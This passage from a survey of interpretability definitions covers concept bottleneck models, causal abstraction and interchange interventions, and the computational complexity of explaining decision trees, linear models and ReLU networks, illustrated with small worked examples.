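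A counterfactual describes what the model would have output if something had been different. The paper's method first moves all the randomness into hidden source variables. In the XOR example with α = 4 and β = -2, the model outputs "yes" with probability 0.88 if one switch is on and 0.12 if both are. Suppose it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" when U is below the relevant probability. If it output "yes" with one switch on, the counterfactual question is whether it would also have done so with both on.

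1. Abduction: the model said "yes", so U was below 0.88.
2. Action: turn on the second switch and keep U as it was.
3. Prediction: the model now says "yes" only if U is below 0.12, which has probability 0.12/0.88, or about 14%.

But a model that drew a separate random number for each setting of the switches would make the same predictions, and for that model the answer is 12%. Answering counterfactual questions about a model therefore requires specifying where its randomness comes from, as well as being able to predict it. The paper suggests that, with the Bayesian treatment, one inference algorithm could in principle handle all three activities.

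### Do lossless concepts exist in practice?

The most direct way to satisfy the conditions is to design a network around them. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes the standard design, the concept bottleneck model. An encoder predicts concepts such as whiskers and tail from an image. A second part takes only those predictions as input and predicts whether the image shows a cat. Training uses labels for both the concepts and the final answer. Because the second part uses only the concept predictions, the concepts limit how accurate the model can be.

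*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) notes that in real settings the concepts typically do not determine the answer. People who label data cannot foresee every concept a later task will need, and labelling is expensive.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-authored both definitions above, takes this as a reason to let other information through the bottleneck (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). On a bird-identification task with 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck model identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 extra, unlabelled activations beside the concepts reached 73.3%. The second model predicted the concepts about equally well. For a typical species, it shared 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted concepts with the strict model, compared with 4.5 shared between two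 training runs of the strict model.

Information that reaches the answer in this way is called leakage, and it can make a model harder to correct. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that a leaky model's accuracy may fall when a user sets a concept to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga finds that some leaky models do stop responding usefully to corrections, but that extra training on examples where every concept already has its true value fixes this. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that it is unclear by what definition a well-trained leaky model is less interpretable. But such a model is less interpretable by the definition that Espinosa Zarlenga helped to write, because its output depends on information outside the concepts, and a user who knows only the concepts cannot always predict it.

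The language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model* show the same tension. A strict bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of an ordinary model of similar size. The best design closed most of this gap by adding a side channel that could not influence how the concept part learned. The paper therefore calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". That seems too strong, because the model is never both accurate and dependent on the concepts alone. It predicts well with the side channel on, but then it uses information outside the concepts, and with the side channel off its perplexity returns to roughly that of the strict bottleneck. The design is still useful because it keeps both versions in one network and lets the user switch between them.

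Larger models raise the question of how many concepts a person can follow. Steerling-8B, a language model built around concepts, has about 33,000 with human-supervised meanings. The paper describing it finds that its next-word predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of these at a time. Cutting the number to 16, which someone could plausibly inspect, made the predictions worse.

### Who checks the encoder?

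The answer itself is always available as a lossless concept. If "mostly black" is the only concept for the network that reports whether an image is mostly black, it determines the output, everyone understands it, and the table has two rows. By the theorem's count, verification takes almost no work. But all of the network's computation now happens in the encoder, between the pixels and the concept, and the table leaves that computation out.

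More informative concepts have the same problem to a lesser degree. If the concept is the number of black pixels, someone still has to show that the encoder counts correctly on all 2^100 images. That is an ordinary verification problem with a precise specification, and it can be as hard as any other. "Whiskers" is worse because nobody can write down exactly which images contain whiskers, so the only standard is people's judgement on the images they have looked at.

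Tests give reasons to doubt that encoders identify concepts reliably. *The Standard Interpretable Model* took one handwritten digit, made copies with increasing amounts of red, and asked three models that developers use to label concepts automatically which copies were redder. The models mostly disagreed with one another and often with the correct order. Two of them could change their answer when the same two images swapped places. For the model that made the most errors, comparing each image's internal representation with a series of reference images recovered the order perfectly, so the representations contained the information needed to answer correctly. Even an encoder that gives the right labels may also rely on features that don't belong to the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier work in which highly accurate concept predictors did this.

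*The Standard Interpretable Model* surveys existing methods and finds that designers know how to build in two of its three conditions, that the output depends only on concepts and that it does so in a simple way. No existing method builds in the third, agreement between the model's concepts and the user's. Developers assume this agreement, train for it or repair it afterwards. So interpretability by design currently gives guarantees about the second half of a network, from concepts to output, on the assumption that the first half, from input to concepts, is right.

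### What the conditions exclude

*Actionable Interpretability* rules out two popular families of methods. Feature attribution fails information invariance because it scores the original inputs, such as single pixels, and does not guarantee that any smaller lossless representation exists. Sparse autoencoders fail structural invariance because the mapping from their features to the output can be any neural network.

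Both verdicts are narrow. A user can learn nearly everything about a linear model with ten familiar inputs from its attribution scores, so the objection is that attribution doesn't guarantee this in general. With sparse autoencoders, the network being described fails the definition, because it was already too complicated for the user before anyone trained an autoencoder on it. The autoencoder may still supply a useful translation, and the 2025 paper listed sparse autoencoders among the ways to find one after training.

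In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also criticise how researchers use sparse autoencoders, but they draw a different conclusion. A low training error shows that a set of features reconstructs the activations sparsely, but other sets may do so too, so calling these features the network's concepts goes beyond the evidence. They want researchers to evaluate and constrain autoencoders better, and they say explicitly that this problem is no reason to discard them.

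They also raise two objections to the symmetries proposal. The first is that it does not specify what goes wrong in practice when a model violates a condition. *The Standard Interpretable Model* has since provided part of an answer. In its language models, an unrestricted side channel cut the average effect of changing a concept to about a third of what it was in the strict bottleneck, so a user would have less control when steering such a model through its concepts. The second objection is that a search limited to concepts people already have will miss whatever else the model relies on. Joshi and colleagues mention evidence that chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts that researchers had extracted from a machine. A requirement to use the players' own concepts would have excluded these useful concepts before the lessons, but might have allowed them afterwards. The definition can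 accommodate this, since it is relative to a user and users can learn, but it does not specify when to change the model and when to teach the user.

The conditions also do not solve the third problem they were meant to address, that a user can predict a model without knowing how it works. Structural invariance compares models as probability distributions over outputs, so it cannot distinguish two networks that always give the same output. On the square, g and the three-unit network k always give the same output, so for any given user, either both meet the condition or neither does.

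## Defining interpretability by matching a network's internal steps

Someone who wants to repair or edit a network needs an account that matches its internal steps as well as its outputs. The most developed standard for such a match is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The weights already give every low-level causal fact about a network, so the aim is a simpler account that still describes the mechanism accurately.

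### Swapping values between runs

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from the others. To intervene on a variable, we replace its rule with a fixed value and recompute everything that depends on it. A network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and a short algorithm is one with far fewer variables. Testing one against the other takes three steps:

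1. Write the proposed account as a causal model.
2. Align the two, by giving each variable of the account its own group of activations and a translation from the group's values to the variable's. Some activations may belong to no group.
3. Run *interchange interventions*. Run the network on a "source" input and record one group's activations. Then run it on a "base" input, overwrite that group with the recorded values, and see what comes out. Do the same to the matching variable in the account.

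The account is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention the alignment covers, translating the network's resulting state gives the account's resulting state. This definition adds interventions to inference equivariance.

To see what the interventions add, consider this account of g:

a(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + |x2|) + ReLU(x1 - |x2|)

It equals g everywhere, because changing the sign of x2 only exchanges the two terms of g. Suppose a researcher proposes it as a description of how g works, and aligns its first term with the sum unit and its second with the difference unit. They take (1, 0) as the base and (0, -1) as the source, and swap in the second value from the source.

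| Run | Sum unit | Difference unit | Output of g | First term | Second term | Output of account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Source (0, -1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base with second value from source | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The difference unit is 1 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing in the network, which still returns 2. In the account, the same swap lowers the second term from 1 to 0 and the output from 2 to 1. The account therefore gets the mechanism wrong, even though it gives the right output for every input. Geiger and colleagues describe this failure in general terms. If two inputs give a group of activations the same value but give the variable matched to that group different values, no translation can be right for both.

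They also use a graded score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the account give the same output. For base and source points drawn at random from the square, this account scores 25/64, or about 39%. Aligning the units the other way round gives the same score.

A coarser alignment does work if we use a single variable to hold both of the account's terms as a pair and align it with both hidden units together. The translation then only has to put the larger value first. But replacing the whole hidden layer with its values from the source input makes the network return its output for that input, so this test shows no more than comparing outputs would. How much a perfect score means depends on how finely the account divides up the computation.

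Researchers can test every swap when there are few enough possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The network matched a simple algorithm (compare the shapes in each pair, then compare the two results) on all of them.

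This is rarely possible for trained networks. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application to networks that judge how two sentences' meanings are related, calls testing every possible hypothesis intractable. It emphasizes swaps that change the output, since a swap with no effect is weak evidence that the aligned activations do anything. Researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample of swaps, so even a perfect score does not guarantee that the match holds for every swap.

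### When the alignment can be anything

So far each variable has had its own neurons, but a neuron in a trained network often helps represent several concepts. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that stores two yes-or-no values along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each neuron carries a mixture of both values. Rotating the coordinates back gives each value its own axis. A method called distributed alignment search learns such a rotation for a real network. The researcher rotates the activations, swaps values in the new coordinates and rotates the result back.

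Nothing in the definition says that this change of coordinates, called an *alignment map*, must be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if it can be any reversible map, the test becomes almost empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
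- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since a layer's activations still determine the input, the map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and write the value of the algorithm's variable into one coordinate, keeping everything else in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map gives activations from which the rest of the network will produce the output the algorithm now requires. The map therefore runs the algorithm itself, whether or not the network does.

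The network g breaks several of these assumptions. Its inputs form a continuum, its hidden layer has no spare unit, and that layer sends both (-1, 0) and (-0.5, 0) to zero. Even so, a strange enough map can make the false account pass every swap. Let the first coordinate be the larger of the two hidden values, and the second be the smaller, plus 10 if it came from the sum unit. In the swap from the table, the base supplies a larger value of 1 and the source supplies a smaller value of 0 from the sum unit. The inverse map turns these into 0 for the sum unit and 1 for the difference unit, and the network returns 1, as the account requires. Some other swaps create combinations that no input produces, such as a "smaller" value above the "larger" one. The inverse map can send each of these to an unused pair of activations with the right total, one of them negative. No rotation can do this, because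 each rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of the two hidden values, and no such sum determines the larger one.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They used networks that were more than 99% accurate on the hierarchical equality task. With a rotation as the map, the simple algorithm's score fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence of where the network makes the comparison. With a nonlinear map, the score was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map still scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

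In their second task, a language model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm identifies the giver and outputs the other person's name. They tried four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so these results go beyond what it covers.

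Training did not always find a map. The score for a third hierarchical equality algorithm, which first copies one of the objects, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear maps were too small. On the language task, the score was also low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Sutter and colleagues suggest that such generalisation should be central to judging an alignment. Testing it helps but is not sufficient, since the score of over 80% on untrained networks was also for examples held out from training.

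Another remedy is to allow only linear maps. On the language task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. They recommend linear maps only to researchers who have reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly. Everyone else has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this. Researchers who use probes had the same debate about how complex a probe should be and never settled it.

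It is unclear how much we would lose by allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but reports no known case of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. This gives the restriction some support, but most searches have used linear methods, which would tend to miss such a case. Geiger and colleagues worry that the restriction would rule out meaningful structure, and want to treat each choice of features as a hypothesis to test. The theorem makes that difficult, because a flexible enough map can make a false hypothesis pass the test.

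### Many accounts of one small network

Even without exotic maps, very different explanations can pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, like the two-switch model earlier. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, so it is small enough to search exhaustively. They then tried both usual ways of finding a mechanistic explanation.

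One way to match a network's internal steps is to find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

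The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its variables. A search using only two algorithms found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This count excludes any alignment that covers only part of another.

Some of the explanations counted here differ only slightly. In another XOR network, a circuit's output unit takes two signals, A and B, and can be read as "not A" or as "B and not A". The two readings differ only when both signals are off, which never happens in a normal run. Forcing both signals off would show which reading is right, but the consistency test uses only values that occur naturally. The figure of 45,543 therefore overstates the number of substantially different explanations. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss, because they had already passed a test based on interventions.

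When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The full network must therefore have either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

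Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an entirely different explanation should be rejected just because it has one extra node. Proving that a circuit agrees with the network, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out to do automatically, would not be enough to identify a single explanation either, since several circuits might have such a proof.

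Two accounts of a network's internal steps may both pass every swap anyone has tried and still place the same step in different units. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs can use whichever account is more convenient, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The choice does matter to an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by editing one unit, because the two accounts may point to different units.

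### Checking each step in both directions

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, so it can miss differences in the internal steps. Suppose a network stores 1/x at some step where the account stores x. Either number determines the other, so every swap carries the same information in both, and the outputs always agree. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the internal steps directly. Its approach borrows from abstract interpretation, which analyses computer programs by replacing exact values with simpler descriptions, such as "positive" instead of 7.

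They divide the network and the account into the same number of steps. After each step, an *abstraction* map turns activations into the account's symbols, and a *concretisation* map turns symbols back into activations. The account is valid with error ε if each of the following holds with probability at least 1 - ε, for every step and for inputs drawn from a stated distribution:

1. Running both from the start through this step gives the same symbols.
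2. Starting from the network's own state just before the step, the account's version of the step gives the same symbols as the network's.
3. If the account replaces the network up to and including this step, the final output stays the same.
4. If the account replaces only this step, the final output stays the same.

The first and third conditions are there because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the whole chain can be wrong on 50%.

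Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model is right 99.76% of the time. In their account, the first half of the model reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second half test the formula against various assignments of true and false to the variables. The model answers "yes" if any of these neurons is active.

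They compared two descriptions of those neurons. The simple one lists assignments for each neuron, any of which switches it on, while the detailed one uses decision trees. The simple description got the pattern of active neurons wrong on about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the detailed one. But when they fed the predicted patterns back into the network, the final answer changed on 0.3% of formulas with the simple description and 1.3% with the detailed one. Someone comparing only outputs would therefore have chosen the simple description, even though it predicted the neurons' activity less accurately.

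The conditions let the researcher decide much, including what counts as "the same symbols". Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' 2023 account of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They first treated two intermediate states as the same if both had identical effects on the rest of the computation, and found no errors. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed on essentially every input. They acknowledge that ignoring differences with no later effect makes the test less able to check the internal steps.

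Whether an account meets the conditions also depends on how we divide the network into steps. If we treat the hidden layer of g as one step, the account with |x2| meets all four conditions perfectly, using an abstraction map that puts the larger value first. But it fails Palumbo and colleagues' second version of the conditions, for networks divided into separate nodes, because the difference unit can be 1 when the second term is either 1 or 0.

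The two maps also need to be restricted, for example to linear functions. Otherwise the conditions can't separate x from 1/x, because a map can compute the reciprocal itself. Palumbo and colleagues reply that an analyst who wants the complexity in the account, not hidden in the maps, would still prefer the true account. That preference is sensible, but it is not one of the four conditions.

### Preferring the shortest faithful account

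*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's wiring (its syntax) from the functions its components compute (its semantics). It defines an interpretation as two maps into terms that people understand. One map explains each component by its place in the wiring, and the other explains it by what it computes. The two must give the same explanation, so a component can't be labelled an "edge detector" because of where it sits if it does not detect edges. The definition also includes a preference for simplicity.

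Agreement is not enough by itself, since "a mathematical function" is a correct label for every component. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require that someone could rebuild each component from its explanation, to within a tolerance ε. Among the accounts that meet this requirement, they prefer the shortest. The reasoning comes from the minimum description length principle, which measures a theory by the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes:

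total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

For g, the short account is wrong on half the square and needs long corrections, while the longer four-piece account needs none. In ordinary statistics, a researcher minimises the combined length of the explanation and its corrections because the data are noisy. Here the network is fully known, so Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum level of faithfulness and minimise only the length of the explanation.

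The length of an explanation depends on who is reading it, so they replace it with an upper bound that a computer can calculate from the model. They then look for *compressive refinements*, which rearrange a model into simpler parts without changing its function. This could automate the search for explanations, but it also makes them less closely tied to the original mechanism. Replacing k with g would seem to count as a refinement, because g computes the same function on the square with fewer units. The result would explain k's function very well but leave out k's third unit.

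The researcher still chooses the vocabulary of the explanation, how to measure the distance between a component and its reconstruction, which inputs to measure it on, and how large it may be. Gauderis and colleagues note that natural inputs test only whether the explanation fits what normally happens, while data from interventions test its causal claims. To reward a compact account, researchers can measure its description length or, as some do, the length of the proof it makes possible.

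### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

If many accounts fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way than to say how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The account of g with |x2| is therefore not equivalent to the literal description of g, because g implements only the literal description, at least if we align one unit with one term.

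Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so they estimate equivalence by sampling:

1. For each of the two networks, find the components outside the circuit for the task and alter them. The altered network should still work in the same way, so it serves as another implementation of the same interpretation.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
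3. Check whether each network is closer to its own altered copy or to the other network.

If the two networks share an interpretation, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way. The score, called *congruity*, is 1 when the comparisons split evenly and 0 when they all go the same way.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose underlying programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and turned each program into 100 different transformers. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks built from the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected broader similarities between programs.

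Sun and Toneva then used a task in which the model names the person who receives something. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between families. This held for models from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, which suggests that a researcher could study a small model and apply the interpretation to a large one. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

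The method doesn't require anyone to write an interpretation down, but it still depends on the earlier choices. Someone has to find a circuit before altering everything outside it, and even the small XOR network had 85 circuits. Someone also has to decide which alignments count as implementing an interpretation. If any map is allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that a network meeting its assumptions implements every algorithm for its task, so the criterion could not be used to distinguish sorting from counting in such a network.

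## Defining interpretability by the cost of answering questions about a model

Another approach treats a model as interpretable if a computer can quickly answer standard questions about it, such as which features were enough to settle a decision, or what would have had to change to reverse it. Unlike the earlier definitions, which judge an account of a network by its predictions or by its match with the network's internal steps, this one needs no account. Barceló and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to test the common belief that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks.

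### Comparing classes of models

They consider models that take yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no verdict. For a given question, a class A of models is *strictly more c-interpretable* than a class B if answering the question for models in A falls within a complexity class K1, answering it for models in B is hard for a complexity class K2, and K2 strictly contains K1. (The "c" stands for complexity.) The results for four questions are:

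| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the verdict? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these features form a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Sigma-2-p-complete |
| How many inputs with these feature values get a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

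#P is the counting counterpart of NP. Its problems ask how many solutions there are, not just whether there is one, and most researchers believe it is harder than the other classes in the table.

If these classes differ, networks are less c-interpretable than trees for all four questions, and less c-interpretable than linear classifiers for all but the counting question. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are more c-interpretable than the other for every question. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so each feature adds a fixed amount to the sum. A program can therefore find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the features by how strongly they favor the verdict and fixing them in that order. In a tree, a feature's effect depends on the branch, and no similarly efficient method exists unless P equals NP.

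Counting the inputs that a model classifies as "yes" is easier for decision trees, because a program can work upwards from the leaves. For a linear classifier, exact counting is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack within a weight limit. A fast algorithm can approximate the linear classifier's count to any desired accuracy, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for neural networks.

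The same method cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones, because networks with only a few layers already reach the highest class for each question. Barceló and colleagues use a finer theory that treats k as a small number separate from the size of the model. They prove that networks with 6 layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 36 layers for the question about flipping the verdict. The proof assumes that the weights have limited precision and that certain classes in the finer theory are distinct.

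### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines the two kinds of reason behind these questions. Let f be the model, x the input, S a set of features and R the remaining features. The notation (x_S; z_R) means an input that takes the features in S from x and those in R from some input z.

- S is a *sufficient reason* for the verdict on x if f(x_S; z_R) = f(x) for every z.
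- S is a *contrastive reason* for it if f(z_S; x_R) ≠ f(x) for at least one z.

These reasons are local because they concern a single input x. A set is a global sufficient or contrastive reason if it meets the corresponding condition for every input x.

Suppose f outputs "yes" when the running example g exceeds 1. At (1, 0), g = 2, so f outputs "yes". If x1 stays at 1, then g stays at 2 whatever x2 is, so {x1} is a sufficient reason. If x2 stays at 0, then g = 2·max(0, x1), which falls to 0 when x1 = 0, so {x2} is not sufficient. The same calculation shows that {x1} is a contrastive reason and {x2} is not. In general, a set of features is contrastive exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient.

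x1 alone determines the output when it is at most 0 or above 0.5, which covers three quarters of the square. Between those values, the output also depends on x2, so the only global sufficient reason is {x1, x2}. But {x1} is a global contrastive reason, because for any x2, setting x1 to -1 gives "no" and setting it to 1 gives "yes".

All the features together are always a sufficient reason, so the useful reasons are small ones. *FAME* calls a reason *minimal* if no feature can be dropped from it, and *minimum* if no other reason has fewer features. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who owns a house, and also anyone who has both a steady job and no debts. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, the job and the lack of debts form a minimal reason, but the house alone is the minimum one. For decision trees, finding a minimal sufficient reason takes polynomial time, while finding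 a minimum one is NP-hard.

Contrastive reasons name the features to change without saying what the other outcome would have required. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) answer "Why P and not Q?" in three parts: what is special to P, what is special to Q, and what both share. In an explanation of why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" could only go in the shared part. Finding the shortest such answer is Sigma-2-p-complete in ordinary propositional logic, so this fuller explanation is also hard to compute. They also use "global" differently, for an explanation that describes essentially all the differences between two classifiers.

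### One language for many questions

Each new kind of explanation would normally need its own definition and its own program. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, propose a single logic, FOIL, in which a user states the question and a general program works out the answer. FOIL allows inputs with gaps, such as (1, 0, ?), and adds two predicates to ordinary first-order logic:

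- Pos(x) means that x has no gaps and the model answers "yes" to it.
- x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x has a value, and may fill some of its gaps.

With these, Full(x), which means that x has no gaps, is ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y). The statement that y is a sufficient reason for the verdict on x becomes

SR(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [(y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z))].

In words, y keeps some of the values in x, and every way of filling y's gaps gets the same verdict as x. One more clause makes the reason minimal by requiring that y is no longer sufficient if any of its values are removed. Another formula tests whether two people who differ only in protected features can get opposite verdicts, which would violate the dependency fairness described earlier. Arenas and colleagues note that this test misses many other forms of unfairness.

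A common language also lets us ask which questions are hard. Even for decision trees, it is NP-hard to determine whether some input that fits a partial description gets a "yes" that survives a change to any single feature. This is a natural question about a loan model, and its hardness casts doubt on the idea that trees are interpretable for every purpose. Questions that use only "there is", or only "for all", take polynomial time on trees. Arenas and colleagues tested 60 random questions of these types on trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features. A cheap personal computer answered them in 0.2 seconds on average and 2.5 seconds at most.

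FOIL can't express counting, so it can't express the last question in the table above or the SHAP scores from earlier. A common language also doesn't make questions about networks easier to answer. For a ReLU network, even checking whether any input produces a "yes", written ∃x Pos(x), is NP-complete, because a network can simulate any logical circuit.

### Reasons that hold with a stated probability

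An exact reason has to hold for every possible input, however unlikely, so it may need to include nearly every feature. A probabilistic reason only has to hold with probability at least δ, for inputs z drawn from a stated distribution. Bassan, Huang and Katz put all the versions into one form. Each has a value function v, and the task is to find the smallest set S for which v(S) ≥ δ:

- Local sufficient: v(S) = Pr[f(z) = f(x), given that z_S = x_S].
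- Local contrastive: v(S) = Pr[f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z_R = x_R].
- Global: the average of the local value over inputs x from the same distribution.

Exact local reasons fit the same scheme if we count possible inputs instead of weighing their probabilities. For the classifier based on g, with points drawn evenly from the square, the sufficient values are:

| Fixed features | Local value at (1, 0) | Global value |
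|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 57% |
| x2 | 25% | 58% |
| x1 | 100% | 92% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

At δ = 90%, {x1} is now a global sufficient reason, although the exact definition required both features.

The computation needed to find a small set depends on how v changes as features are added. We call v *monotone* if adding a feature never lowers it. The local value in the table is not monotone, since fixing x2 at 0 reduces it from 31% to 25%. This happens because points with x2 near 0 are less likely than average to get a "yes". Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the global value is always monotone. It averages over all possible values of x2, and the gains at some values at least make up for the losses at others.

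A function is *supermodular* if a feature's contribution never shrinks as the set grows. For example, adding x2 raises the global sufficient value by 1 point when nothing else is fixed, but by 8 points when x1 is already fixed. A function is *submodular* if the contribution never grows. Redrawing only x2 at random changes the verdict 8% of the time, but redrawing x2 along with x1 raises the rate only from 42% to 43%. If the features are independent, the global sufficient value is always supermodular and the global contrastive value is always submodular. Neither local value has such a guarantee.

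Monotonicity makes a simple search work. The search starts with all the features, repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers v least, and stops when any further removal would take v below δ. If v is monotone, the remaining set is minimal, since removing several features can't leave v higher than removing just one of them.

Without monotonicity, the search can stop too early. Suppose each of two independent switches is on 10% of the time, and a model answers "yes" when they match. For an input with both switches on, the local value is 100% if both are fixed, 10% if only one is fixed and 82% if neither is. With δ = 80%, the search stops immediately and keeps both switches, because removing either one lowers the value to 10%, even though the empty set also meets the threshold.

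This explains why the simple search can find a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any neural network when the distribution is a fixed dataset. A program can compute the global value by running the network on every row and comparing the outputs of rows that have the same values for the features in S. A local value is just as easy to compute from the dataset, but finding a minimal local reason remains NP-hard.

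Finding the smallest possible set of features is harder still. For global contrastive reasons, a search that adds features one at a time finds a set whose size is within some factor of the smallest, and that factor grows only logarithmically with the number of rows. For global sufficient reasons, the factor also depends on how much a feature's contribution changes as other features are added. For local reasons, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest, even with a single row, unless P equals NP. The two global results assume that features are independent, which is rarely true of real data.

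Relying on a fixed dataset is also a serious weakness. Suppose the dataset consists of 1,000 random points from the square. Almost certainly, no two have the same x2, so fixing x2 leaves only the original row. The global value of {x2} is therefore 100% on the dataset but 58% over the whole square. The search could return x2 as a perfect explanation of a classifier that depends mainly on x1. Rounding the values into bins would help, but the result would then depend on the bin size and would still describe only the rows in the dataset.

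### Computing reasons with a verifier

A verifier avoids this problem, because it can check a local sufficient reason against infinitely many inputs. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, explain image classifiers in this way. They allow each pixel to change by at most a chosen amount ε, and then:

1. Rank the pixels by how much changing each one alone affects the network's confidence.
2. Starting with the least sensitive pixel, ask the verifier whether the verdict stays the same when this pixel and all those freed so far vary by up to ε.
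3. If the answer is "holds", free the pixel. Otherwise, keep it in the explanation.

The verifier has to be sound for the explanation to be sufficient, and complete for it to be minimal. If the verifier returns "unknown", the program keeps a pixel that may not matter. On a small network that classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, a complete verifier gave explanations of 181 pixels on average. An incomplete one was faster (106 seconds instead of 175), but its explanations averaged 331 pixels.

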